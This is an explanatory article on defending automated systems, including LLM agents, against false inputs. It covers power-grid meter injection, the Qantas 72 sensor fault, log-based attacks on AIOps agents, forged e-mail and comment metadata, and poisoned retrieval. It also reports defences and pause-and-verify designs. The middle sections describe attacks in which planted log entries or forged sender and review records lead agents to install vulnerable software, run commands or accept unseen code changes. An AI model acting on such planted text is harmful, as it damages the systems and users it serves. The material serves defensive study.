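The attacker has to know H and alter the right meters before the computer makes its estimate. The three researchers acknowledge that neither is easy. In their simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, however, changing 10 meters was usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one state variable. They used a simplified linear model of the grid, which real control centres also sometimes use. In the factory example, any undetected change must affect at least two of the three meters, so protecting two of them would stop it.

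This attack passes the residual test on the first reading, because the test only checks whether readings from the same moment are consistent with one another. Comparing the new estimate with the previous one might reveal the sudden jump from 10 to 16 megawatts, but such a jump could look normal if the factory sometimes switches on a large machine.

### Qantas Flight 72

Filters that compare readings over time have weaknesses too. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose dropped and it fell 690 feet in 23 seconds. The dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. Nobody had attacked the aircraft, but *In-flight upset* (2011), the report by Australia's transport accident investigators, the ATSB, traces the dive to a fault that produced two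 false readings a little over a second apart.

The readings concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wings lose lift, so the flight computers push the nose down. Three separate units supplied this angle. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, but they also compared all three values with the median 25 times a second. They had two rules for a value that differed too much:

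1. If unit 1 or 2 deviated from the median, the computers ignored both current values and used the last valid result for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a unit deviated for more than one second, the computers rejected its data for the rest of the flight.

When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers took one new average of units 1 and 2 without making the usual comparison or limiting how fast the value could change. The designers had apparently not considered that one short spike might be followed by another at exactly that moment.

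About two minutes before the dive, unit 1 had begun to send out false values as if they were valid. One spike started the 1.2-second hold, during which the computers used an angle of 2.3°. A second spike, of 50.6°, was present when the hold ended. The computers averaged it with the correct value from unit 2:

(50.6° + 2.3°) / 2 ≈ 26°

They treated this as a dangerously high angle and pitched the nose down. After the spike, the limit on rapid changes took effect again and made things worse, because the false value could fall only gradually. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilot's control stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. Less than three minutes later, a more complicated series of spikes caused a second, smaller dive.

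The ATSB could not read this sequence directly from the flight recorder, so Airbus reconstructed it in simulations. These reproduced the recorded movements when the second spike continued for about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended. The whole spike must have lasted less than one second, because a longer one would have made the computers permanently reject unit 1 and would therefore have been harmless.

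The other two units worked correctly throughout the flight, and taking the median of the three values would have excluded the spikes. The computers used the median for most other measurements, but not for this one, because the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft and the sensor for unit 1 was on the left. If the aircraft slipped sideways, the two sensors on the right could both be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong even if the left sensor was correct.

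This was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus redesigned the filter afterwards. The accidental fault had to match the 1.2-second interval by chance, but an attacker who knew the interval and could inject readings could match it deliberately. That is a reason to be careful with fixed waiting times.

### False entries in system logs

Large websites constantly produce data about their own condition, called telemetry. It includes logs of individual events, measurements such as the number of errors per minute, and records of the path each request takes through the system. Companies have begun to let AI agents read this telemetry, find the cause of a fault, and propose or carry out a repair. This field is called AIOps, short for AI for IT operations.

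Outsiders can write to some of this telemetry without breaking into anything. If someone asks a website for a user who doesn't exist, the website may record the requested name in its error log, where the agent later reads it. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested log entries that contained a false explanation of a fault and a harmful repair, such as returning to an old software version with known security holes or weakening a security setting.

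The researchers tested this attack on three simulated applications with two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. An attack counted as successful if the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted. A separate language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 cases they checked by hand.

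| Test condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All 180 runs | 90% |
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking site | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |

The paper also lists 20 failed runs, which would make the overall rate 89%. The hotel site was harder to attack because outsiders could plant text only in recorded web addresses, which garbled it. Both models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old. GPT-4.1 more often identified the entries as out of place in a log, so current models may do better still, but the study doesn't test them.

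Ten conventional prompt injections, each tried three times in the setting that had been easiest to attack, all failed. The agent identified the entry as malicious in more than half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others. The trading tests showed the same pattern, but the comparison is less clean here because the successful entries recommended an action as well as giving false evidence. They succeeded because the recommendation looked like a solution to the agent's own task.

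Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software. This is a problem for companies that ask an engineer to approve each repair. The engineer sees correct information that no outsider should know, and may trust the rest of the report because of it. The researchers did not test how engineers would respond.

The request that plants a false entry takes a fraction of a second, but the entry stays in the log for as long as the log is kept. The attacker can also influence when the agent reads it, because many agents start work after an alert about unusually many errors, and any visitor can cause errors. Results were similar in a further test where the agent ran on a schedule with no alert.

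The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, identifies the parts of each log entry that an outsider can fill in before the agent starts. It replaces those parts with neutral labels, so the agent sees "User#12" instead of the text an outsider typed. None of the attacks succeeded against this defence, and the researchers found no practical loss in the agent's ability to solve real faults. Three existing prompt injection detectors had often missed the log entries used in these attacks.

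This defence works because an engineer can usually repair a server without knowing what visitors typed. It wouldn't work for a search agent, which can't answer a question after deleting everything that strangers wrote. The defence can also fail if the developers overlook an entry, if a log has no regular structure, or if the attacker controls one of the agent's tools. It removes only text and leaves the number of errors in the telemetry, so someone who deliberately causes real errors might still lead the agent to look for a fault that doesn't exist.

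A later paper, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), describes a way to fix the diagnosis afterwards. Developers divided the search for the cause into four stages and recorded each one, so they could find the stage that had gone wrong and rerun the work from there with a correction. That helps if the agent has only proposed a repair. If it has already installed a vulnerable version of the software, an attacker may have exploited it before anyone replays the log.

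## What can show that a reading is false?

Replaying an agent's work can locate a false log entry after it has caused harm. To prevent the harm, the agent needs some sign that the entry is false before acting on it. The obvious place to look is the data itself, which for news, web pages and logs means the text.

### Can a filter recognise a false report by its text?

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter can't reliably tell whether an item is false by reading only that item. A false report that a chief executive was arrested overnight can have the same length, tone and details as a true one, and the text doesn't show whether the arrest happened. A filter that treats identical texts the same way must stop both reports or neither.

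The argument has three premises:

1. The filter sees one item and nothing else.
2. Some false reports look just like true ones.
3. Attackers are able to write such reports, and do.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 reports of this kind, ten of them false. If the filter stops half of them, it will stop about five false reports and 495 true ones. A general limit applies to any filter that answers yes or no:

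share of false reports stopped − share of true reports stopped ≤ d

Here d measures how much the texts of false and true reports differ. It is 0 if both groups contain the same mix of texts and 1 if they have no text in common. If d is 0.2, a filter that blocks 60% of the false reports must also block at least 40% of the true ones.

A filter strict enough to block the false tariff headline of April 2025 would probably also have blocked the nearly identical true one two days later.

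The second premise fails for implausible claims. A filter can reject a price of $5.8 billion for one token and lose almost no true reports. But an attacker can choose a more plausible false value, and true events are sometimes implausible too. The SafeSearch experiments showed that many false pages are also clumsy enough for a small model to spot. Schlichtkrull points out that language models can imitate the style of trustworthy writing, so attackers have little reason to keep writing clumsy pages.

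The first premise fails if the agent can compare the item with data it already holds. Wang and Saxena exclude this case from their argument. Their false indicator panel often misled GPT-5 even though the model had the real indicators, so ordinary software should make such comparisons wherever it can. But a trading agent can't check a report of an arrest against its price data. An attacker may also be able to falsify several readings so that they agree with each other, which is how false meter readings pass the residual test in a power grid.

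Wang and Saxena make the empirical claim that true and false reports are similar, but they have not measured the similarity by running a filter on a mixture of both. Their indirect evidence is that the phrases that made their false arrest report effective, such as "breaking", also appear in genuine breaking news. The argument is most convincing for a plausible report that the agent can't check against its own data and that nobody has yet denied.

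### What does a signature prove?

Provenance is evidence of where a reading came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. A digital signature can provide this evidence. The publisher's software computes the signature, a code, from the reading and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact reading.

A signature could have exposed the forged Emulex press release, because the forger didn't have the company's key. Wang and Saxena suggest that trading agents could act only on claims the company itself has attested, for example in a filing with the US markets regulator. They add that nobody has yet built the infrastructure for this. Such a rule would make agents ignore true early reports, since news of an arrest may reach the press well before the company files anything.

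A signature can verify who sent a message, but not whether the message is true. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's real account to falsely report explosions at the White House. If that account had signed its posts automatically, the false one would have carried a valid signature. A company can also sign a false statement about itself. Signatures therefore narrow down who could have lied, which is useful when the agent has good reason to trust the remaining candidates.

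### Forged metadata

The agent also has to read the provenance correctly, usually from metadata (information about an item, such as the sender of an e-mail or the author of a comment). *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can forge metadata without breaking into the service that supplies it.

An e-mail service fills in the sender's address, while the sender writes the body. In the attack, the body contains text that resembles a second e-mail from someone else. Ordinary software follows exact rules about where the body ends, so it treats all of that text as part of the first e-mail. A language model reads the address and body as one continuous text and may treat it as e-mails from two people, even if the imitation is inexact.

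Choi and colleagues tried this on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts with structured records such as e-mails and comments. In a related test, adding a false button to a simplified description of a web page misled the models in 33.3% to 100% of attempts.

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A stranger's comment appeared to come from the maintainer of a software project, and the agents prepared to run the command it recommended. The agents asked the user for approval first, but their explanation also attributed the comment to the maintainer, so the researchers expect that a user would probably agree.

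In another demonstration, the forged text imitated the record of a check. The user had asked the agent to review a code change before accepting it. The agent concluded from the forged record that it had already fetched and read the code, and accepted a change it had never seen. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports. The same trick could work against a pause-and-verify check if the only proof of the check is text that the model reads.

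One remedy is to mark the real metadata with a random label that the attacker can't predict. This reduced the attacks' success rate to 3% or less for structured records and to zero for web pages. If the attacker knew the label, the web page attack still worked in 60% to 100% of attempts. Labeling the records lowered the two Claude models' accuracy on ordinary questions by five to seven percentage points but hardly changed the other models' accuracy. Removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text also stopped most attacks on the records, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 81–85% to 68–72%.

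*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, has the agent's software write the sender's identity, the channel and the time into an envelope around each message. The model's instructions tell it to trust only the envelope. The design responds to an earlier case in which someone copied the owner's display name and gained full control of an agent. If the model reads the envelope as text, an attacker might be able to imitate the envelope too. It would be safer for the software itself to check the sender and block any action the real sender has no right to request.

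### When do two sources count as two?

Comparing a reading with other feeds can expose a lie from a genuine source, which checking provenance can't. If a false item has a 0.01 probability of reaching each of two independent feeds, the probability that both carry it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

Now suppose the second feed copies the first some of the time. If c is the share of cases in which it copies, then

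P(both false) = c·p + (1 − c)·p²

With c at one half, this gives 0.005 + 0.00005, or about 0.005, which is fifty times the figure for independent feeds. Adding more feeds of the same kind doesn't help much. If a third feed also copies the first half the time, the probability that all three are false is about 0.0026, compared with one in a million for three independent feeds. Even when the second feed copies in only 1% of cases, a shared falsehood is about twice as likely as it would be without copying.

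These figures apply better to accidental errors than to attacks. Someone who can post a false claim on one public website can usually post it on several, so a second post adds almost no evidence that the claim is true. Wang and Saxena therefore say that corroboration depends on whether the sources are independent, not on how many there are. Models often seem to count sources anyway, as Gemini 3 Flash did in Chen and colleagues' product recommendation tests.

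A more useful test is whether the same attacker could have reached both sources. The weather stations around the Paris airport pass this test. Two news articles that cite the same social media post fail it, even if their publishers are unrelated. An agent that counted outlets would have found many repeating the false tariff headline.

A false report of bad news can make the share price fall when other traders act on it. An agent that takes the fall as confirmation may therefore be treating their reaction to the report as evidence that the report is true.

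### How many liars can a median tolerate?

When several sources report a number, the agent can take the median, the middle value after sorting. If at most f of 2f + 1 reports are falsified, the median can't fall outside the range of the remaining reports.

The median is value number f + 1 in the sorted list, so at least f + 1 reports are no higher than it. At most f of those come from liars, so at least one is honest. By the same reasoning, at least one honest report is no lower than the median. The median is therefore between two honest reports or equal to one of them.

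Suppose three honest reporters put the price of ether at $1,998, $2,000 and $2,003, and two liars report $8,000. The median is $2,003, while the mean is about $4,400. If one of the honest reporters also starts reporting $8,000, the median becomes $8,000. The Chainlink feed for ether has 31 reporters, so it could tolerate up to 15 liars.

The median rule guarantees only that the result stays within the range of honest reports, and honest reporters can be wrong. If they all read the price on one distorted exchange, every honest report is false and so is the median. Because of the risk of such shared errors, Airbus had not used a median for the angle of attack.

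### Answering from each document separately

An agent can limit the influence of each document, even though documents don't have a middle value. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called RobustRAG. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents returned by a search. The model normally reads all the documents together, so one false document can affect how it interprets the rest. RobustRAG has the model write a separate answer from each document and then combines the answers. In one version, it extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and asks the model for a final answer based on them.

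This makes it possible to prove that some answers are safe. Xiang and colleagues work out every set of keywords that an attacker controlling one of ten documents could produce. If the final answer is correct for all of them, nothing the attacker writes in that document can make it wrong. On one set of 100 questions about recent news, the method answered 71% correctly without an attack and guaranteed a correct answer for 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly and guaranteed none. Answers without a guarantee could still survive a particular attack, and the attacks tested succeeded at most 15% of the time, down from over 90%. The models were small and are now old, but the guarantee comes from the method of counting, so it doesn't depend on a model's ability to recognise lies.

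The limit is similar to that of the median. Xiang and colleagues note that useful honest documents have to outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't work out the answer from the documents alone. Honest documents that don't address the question don't count, so ten search results may offer little protection if only two are relevant.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also start with separate answers, but then look for contradictions between them:

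1. The language model answers the question from each document alone.
2. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
3. The program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The language model writes its final answer from that set.

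In the invented law example from Synthetic Web, one false article contradicted four true ones about the maximum fine. The four true articles form the largest consistent set. The false article's attempt to discredit them would have no effect here, because the model doesn't read it alongside the others until after the selection.

Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini answered 76% of questions about recent news correctly using Shen and colleagues' method and 77% using ordinary RAG. When the researchers planted instructions in the top-ranked document, accuracy fell to 70% with their method and 49% with ordinary RAG. They report similar trends for planted false statements.

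If the second model never made a mistake, the program would select exactly the honest documents as long as the malicious ones made up less than half. With an imperfect model, the proof covers attackers who control up to a fifth of the documents. The chance of selecting a malicious one then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. But the proof also requires that the model rarely label a pair of honest documents as contradictory by mistake. With eight honest documents, the error rate for these pairs has to be below about 6%. The model that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on deliberately difficult examples, although only some of its errors are false contradictions.

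The two teams share several members but disagree about search rankings. Xiang and colleagues consider rankings unreliable because attackers can manipulate them, while Shen and colleagues use them to break ties because search engines have spent decades resisting manipulation. The Cornell Tech experiments support Xiang's earlier, more cautious view, because the attack they tested added text to pages that already ranked well.

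Both methods can reject true reports of recent events. If a company replaced its chief executive ten minutes ago, one true report may contradict nine older pages. A program that keeps the largest consistent set would discard the new report and keep the outdated answer. Both methods also take more work. For ten documents, Shen and colleagues' method needs ten separate answers, 45 comparisons and a final answer.

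### Fact-checking before acting

An agent can also look for evidence about a particular claim. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull proposes that agents borrow the methods of automated fact-checking. The agent would first decide which claims matter enough to check. It would then search for evidence, assess how reliable the sources are, decide whether to believe each claim, and explain the decision to its user.

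He tested two parts of this on the nineteen models that had passed on misleading documents to users: a sentence refuting the document and a critical description of its source. The table shows the average share of misleading documents that the models still passed on.

| Information given to the model | Misleading documents passed on |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Refutation | 39% |
| Warning about the source | 15% |
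| Both | 5% |

These figures measure how much correct evidence helps once the agent has it. Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings himself, so the models didn't have to find them. A model could also have scored perfectly by rejecting everything, because all sixty documents were misleading. The source warnings worked better than the refutations for every model, but they would help less against a hijacked account, whose owner may have an excellent reputation.

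Finding the evidence is harder. Schlichtkrull cites results from 2024 in which the best systems judged 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly, though newer systems may do better. He also recommends searching existing fact-checks, which works well because false claims often recur. This helps little against a new, brief distortion, because nobody has had time to write about it. Fake charities present the same difficulty, because people want to donate immediately after a disaster, before reliable information about the collectors is available. Without protection, the models passed on 99.5% of the misleading documents about charities, more than in any other category.

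### Several analysts reading one feed

Some developers divide a trading decision among several agents, hoping that one will catch another's mistake. Wang and Saxena compared three such pipelines with a single agent. In the linear pipeline, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In the star pipeline, three analysts separately assess the company's finances, technical indicators and market mood, and an aggregator combines their assessments for the trader. In the debate pipeline, three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

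Each pipeline received five texts, one for each kind of false information, on eight stocks, with five repetitions. An attack succeeded if the pipeline's action differed from what the single agent would have done without the attack.

| Pipeline | All five texts | False fact | False indicator panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 100% | 88% |
| Linear | 28% | 12% | 28% |
| Star | 9% | 12% | 3% |
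| Debate | 74% | 100% | 78% |

A pipeline could look resistant just because it trades differently from the single agent, so Wang and Saxena also compared each pipeline's decisions with its own decisions on the ordinary feed. By that measure, the attack's success rate was 10% for star, 31% for linear and 84% for debate.

They attribute the failure of debate to a false consensus. The analysts repeated the claim to one another until the trader saw three analysts who agreed. All three had taken the claim from the same text, so their agreement added no evidence.

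In the star pipeline, the aggregator compared the claim with the other assessments and the real indicators, then gave the trader a cautious summary. The false claim still appeared in some agent's output in every run, but the trader usually didn't act on it. Comparison with real data can explain why the indicator panel attack almost stopped working, but it is a less convincing explanation for the false fact, which contradicted none of the indicators. The linear pipeline also reduced the false fact's success rate to 12%, without three analysts to compare. Both pipelines may have worked mainly by turning a definite claim into a hedged one, and hedged reports had already been less effective against the single agent.

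If so, the star pipeline would probably also hesitate over a true report of an arrest. Wang and Saxena put its false alarm rate at about zero, but they measured it on the ordinary feed, where the agent traded only one of the eight stocks. They didn't test the pipeline on genuine alarming news. Its three analysts also couldn't corroborate anything independently, since they all read the same feed. Wang and Saxena consider agreement between separate feeds the stronger form of this defence, but they haven't tested it.

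## What would a pause-and-verify check consist of?

A pause-and-verify check holds back an agent's action until evidence arrives from a second source, so that the source can expose a false reading before the agent acts on it. The check has five parts: a trigger, a hold, verification, a release rule, and a default for when no answer comes.

Suppose a bicycle factory has a purchasing agent that orders 10,000 bearings a month at about $4 each. One morning, the supplier's online catalogue lists them at $0.40. An attacker may have altered the page, an employee may have misplaced a decimal point, or the supplier may be clearing its warehouse. The agent plans to buy 100,000 bearings for $40,000. If the supplier charges the old price, the order will cost $400,000.

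### The five parts

The trigger should react to a sudden change, a stale reading, or a large or irreversible action. The price of the bearings has fallen by 90%, so a threshold of 30% would catch the drop. The software should compare each price with the last confirmed one, not only with the previous reading. Otherwise an attacker could cut the reported price by 20% ten times and reach $0.43 without setting off the trigger. A stale reading needs its own rule because a feed that has stopped updating shows no change.

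The check should consider the size of the action because some false values look ordinary, like the 2.85% error in Aave's oracle. But a false price also distorts the apparent size of an order. A $50,000 spending limit wouldn't stop a purchase that seems to cost $40,000 but would cost $400,000 at the last confirmed price. The software should therefore value purchases at the higher of the new price and the last confirmed one. A lending program would value collateral at the lower of the two.

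The hold stops the bulk order. It should also stop the agent from cancelling orders with other suppliers or saving $0.40 in its notes as the normal price. The limit has to apply to the total quantity, or the agent could split the purchase into ten smaller orders. During the hold, the agent can still read, compare offers and buy other goods. If the factory needs its usual 10,000 bearings, the software can allow that order at up to $4 each, paid to the account on file.

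A hold lengthens A, the delay between a reading and the action. Sometimes the factory can instead lengthen U, the time it has to undo the action. For example, if the supplier allows free cancellation until it ships the goods, the agent can order now and verify the price before they ship.

To verify the price, the agent can read the catalogue again later, ask a person, or use a second channel, such as calling the supplier's sales office on the number in the contract rather than the one on the suspicious page. How long to wait before the second reading depends on how long such falsehoods usually last. If a person decides, they need to see the reading and its source, not just the agent's explanation, because the explanation may add convincing true details to a false conclusion, as happened in the tests with system logs.

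The release rule sets in advance what evidence is enough to end the hold. Here it could require both a confirmation from the sales office and a later reading that still shows $0.40. The release should cover one order, with a fixed supplier, account, quantity and maximum price, and it should expire. It shouldn't allow the agent to trust the catalogue in general. A hold also shouldn't end just because its time is up. On Qantas Flight 72, the flight computers ignored the sensor for 1.2 seconds and then accepted its next value without comparing it with the other sensors' values.

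If nobody answers before the deadline, the default applies, so the purchasing agent drops the bulk order and makes its usual purchase. Some systems can't default to doing nothing. A flight computer always needs some value for the angle of attack, so its default has to be another reading or the last valid one.

In pseudocode, the check looks like this:

```
attempt(order, reading):
    approved = terms(order)        # payee, item, quantity, maximum price
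    if jumped(reading) or stale(reading) or exposure(order) > limit:
        hold(order)
        answer = verify(reading, deadline)
        if answer == "false":
            cancel(order); return
        if answer == "none":
            run_default(order); return
    current = read_again(order)    # immediately before sending
    if current violates approved:
        cancel(order); alert_person(); return
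    send(order, approved)
```

If the final check fails, the program alerts a person instead of starting again, because a page that kept changing could otherwise keep the agent in a loop.

### Checking again at the moment of action

The final check is necessary because the price can change after the sales office has confirmed it. Security researchers call this problem time of check to time of use. It is an old problem in operating systems, where an attacker can swap a file after a program checks it and before the program opens it. Language-model agents are especially exposed because they may take many seconds to act on the data they read.

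In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. In 56 of them, an early step read something and a later step depended on it not having changed. They labelled these tasks by hand as potentially vulnerable, without attacking them.

They then tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to encourage fresh checks reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor detected 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. The third defence combined two tools into one, so that the second step followed the first with no model reasoning in between. In the chat tasks, this cut the gap between the steps from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If each task ran once, that is a drop from about eight runs to five,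 too few to judge reliably how well the combination works.

Joining the tools is the most promising of the three, but the purchasing agent's model then no longer receives the result of the first step before the second one happens. A fixed rule inside the joined tool therefore has to compare the current price with the approved one.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a web page changes while an agent is planning its next click. In one case, the user asked the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 when it clicked. All ten open-source browser agents in the study failed this case and every other case in which a price or the available stock changed. Three withstood layout changes because they selected a particular button rather than a position on the screen. That didn't help with prices,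 because the correct button stayed the same when the price changed.

Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates had no measurable effect. Jiang and colleagues then added software that recorded every relevant change to the page while the agent was planning and cancelled the click if it found one. On one of the ten agents, this reduced the share of cases with a failure from 100% to 0%, across 14 cases with ten runs each. The check took less than 0.05 seconds. Harmless changes such as a new advertisement can also cancel a click, and the researchers acknowledge that this may cause unnecessary pauses.

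A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click. If the page changed once at a random moment during ten seconds of planning, the chance of the change falling in that gap would be about 1.3%. Jiang and colleagues consider attacking during this gap impractical because the attacker can't predict when it will occur.

The attacker may not need to predict when the click will come. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a page that waits for the click before replacing the recipient of a payment. The paper's proposed defence records the recipient and amount that the user approved and compares them with the request as it leaves the browser. If they differ, the software stops the payment and asks the user again. This works no matter when the page changed.

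Even that comparison can miss a change on the seller's side. If the factory's request contains only an item number and a quantity, the supplier's server adds the price later. The safest order therefore includes a maximum price, and the seller or payment service rejects the order if the price charged would be higher. A limit order on a stock exchange works this way. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar check for browsers, which would carry out an action only if a stated condition still held at that moment.

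Little research exists on this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of security research on coding agents, lists only two papers on it, apparently those by Lilienthal and Hong and by Jiang and colleagues.

### Why should the stop sit outside the model?

A stop is outside the model if the model can propose an order but can't send it. A separate program holds the password or key, runs the check, and sends the order only if the check passes. The model can still help find evidence, but it can't change the limits or declare the check complete. If the agent has another way to pay, such as a stored credit card number, it can bypass the stop.

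The main reason for this arrangement is that a misled model is bad at detecting that it has been misled. In the Salesforce experiments, agents searched less and reported more confidence after reading a false document. The model may also treat a check as already done, as the coding agents did when Choi and colleagues forged a code review record. A separate program should therefore keep its own record of the check and ignore any claim about it in the text the model reads.

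Speed is another reason to halt trading without asking the model, since an agent such as TradingAgents needs minutes for each decision. Wang and Saxena recommend an automatic halt. If the price moves by more than three standard deviations within a minute, software freezes new orders, cancels non-essential pending ones, and does not start another round of reasoning. The software should also require stronger evidence to resume trading than to stop, so that one short spike doesn't switch the halt on and off repeatedly.

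They also want hard loss limits that the model can't override. A program should calculate the loss from the broker's or exchange's data, not from numbers the model extracted from a news item. When an agent reaches its limit, it should stop trading and keep its position. An automatic sale could push the price down far enough to make other agents reach their limits and sell too.

These rules can't verify that a price is true. Someone who distorts the broker's feed could still trigger a halt on purpose, so the owner has to weigh the harm from false alarms against the protection the rules provide.

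Developers of general-purpose agents have mostly relied on asking the user to confirm actions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the model to ask permission before taking actions with real consequences, such as purchases. A month later, Anthropic described similar confirmations for its browser extension. In October 2025, Google described a safety service, separate from its computer-use model, that assesses each proposed action before the software carries it out.

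If the model asks for confirmation only because it was trained to, the check still depends on the model. Google's arrangement is closer to what is needed to guard against a false reading. But when the type of action triggers the confirmation, the user gets the same question whether the bearings cost $4 or $0.40, unless the software also shows the last confirmed price. Users who approve many ordinary purchases may stop reading the question.

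### Delayed prices

MakerDAO, a lending program on Ethereum now called Sky, built the hold into its price oracle. Its price module stores two prices for each type of collateral, the one in use and the next one. The next price normally takes effect after an hour, and the module then records a new one. Everyone can see a price an hour before the program uses it.

Suppose ether costs $2,000 and the module records a false price of $200. The program keeps using the $2,000 price for the next hour, so borrowers can repay their debts or add collateral before anyone can liquidate their loans. Holders of MakerDAO's governance token can also vote to freeze the module, which keeps the old price in use. If they don't, the false price takes effect when the hour ends.

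The delay works only if someone is watching and can act within the hour. MakerDAO lets a freeze bypass the waiting period for ordinary changes. Moonwell had the opposite arrangement, with immediate liquidations and a slow correction.

An attacker who knows the hourly schedule can still time a distortion to coincide with the reading. A false price that enters the module waits an hour and can then stay in use for another hour, even though the market price has long since recovered. The check has to compare the waiting price with the current market price during the delay, because the delay alone doesn't remove a false price.

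### Dispute windows

A dispute window lets people challenge a reported fact before a program acts on it. UMA, a service that gives blockchain programs answers about real events, works roughly as follows:

1. Someone reports an answer and deposits a bond, a sum of money that they lose if the answer turns out to be wrong.
2. Anyone can challenge the answer during a fixed period, often two hours, by depositing a bond of the same size.
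3. If nobody challenges it, the program accepts the answer.
4. If somebody does, holders of UMA's token vote on it, and the losing side forfeits its bond.

The cost of a challenge discourages frivolous objections, but it can discourage justified ones too. Suppose both bonds are worth B, and the winner gets half of the loser's bond. If p is the probability that the voters will side with the challenger, the challenge pays on average only if

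p × B/2 > (1 − p) × B

which means that p must be above two thirds. Someone who thinks an answer is probably false, but gives it only a 60% chance of losing the vote, would have no financial reason to object. People with money at stake in the result may challenge it at lower odds.

The vote can also produce a false result. In March 2025, UMA's voters accepted a claim that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not signed one. One large holder had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket, which uses UMA for many of its bets, let the result stand.

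A dispute window would probably not have stopped the payouts on the Paris temperatures either. The bets depended on what one station recorded, and that station did record 21.9°C. A challenger would have needed a rule that allowed evidence from neighbouring stations.

The three checks differ in who can intervene and in what happens if nobody does:

| Check | Who can intervene | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
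| Purchasing agent's hold | The supplier or the factory's buyer | The agent drops the bulk order |
| MakerDAO's delayed price | Token holders can freeze it, and borrowers can protect their loans | The new price takes effect |
| UMA's dispute window | Anyone who deposits a bond | The program accepts the reported answer |

If no one responds, the action is blocked in the first case and allowed in the other two. Allowing it keeps a program running without staff, but an attacker then only has to avoid notice until the deadline. Blocking is the better default for a rare and irreversible purchase.

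### Limiting the action instead of stopping it

A check can limit the size of an order as well as allow or block it. In their study of false news, Wang and Saxena describe a reference defence for trading agents that limits order size. It has three stages, and developers can replace or omit any of them.

The first stage is an ordinary text filter. It looks for hidden instructions and urgent phrases, and lets the item pass, adds a warning or blocks it. Wang and Saxena included this stage partly to demonstrate how many true reports such a filter would stop. The second stage gives the item a trust score between 0 and 1. It compares the item with the agent's own market data, a table of companies and other sources. The third stage uses that score to limit how far the item can change the agent's position:

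largest change = t × f × B

Here t is the trust score, B is the account's buying power, and f is the largest share of B that a fully trusted item may move. If B is $20,000 and f is 25%, an item with a trust score of 0.2 could change the position by at most $1,000. In Wang and Saxena's replay, a single false item led to an order of about $16,000.

The limit has to cover all items that make the same claim. Otherwise, an attacker could post the story sixteen times and get the same $16,000 order in small steps.

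Wang and Saxena have not published any test results for this defence, though they offer their results for the undefended agent and the star pipeline as points of comparison. The trust score, the limit and a related rule requiring stronger evidence for larger trades are only proposals. Wang and Saxena expect developers to adopt such rules early because they need only small changes to existing agents.

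Their usual measure counts any changed decision as a success, so it would also be a poor test of the limit. An agent that bought $1,000 of stock because of a false report would count the same as one that bought $16,000. A useful test would measure the size of the wrongly placed orders and how often the limit reduced a trade based on true news.

### What do published trading agents include?

For the FARSIGHT framework, Wang and Saxena looked for these controls in 15 published designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes a halt that works without waiting for a language model. They gave twelve designs no credit for fast reactions and gave the other three partial credit. TradingAgents, for example, has a risk team that can overrule a trade, but its members are language models that have to discuss the trade first.

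None of the papers describes recording where news came from or requiring a second source to confirm it. Eight designs received partial credit for other precautions. Six combine several opinions by methods such as voting or debate, and two use selected or simulated data. A running system may have a control that its paper doesn't mention, so Wang and Saxena also examined the code of the seven designs with released code.

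They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 audit each release three times, searched the code automatically for features such as order submission, and resolved disagreements by reading the relevant lines. The three audits agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. None of the seven releases enforces a loss limit or a maximum position outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss price is just a field the model fills in. FinAgent contains a stop-loss strategy the program never uses, and QuantAgent's release lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss described in its paper.

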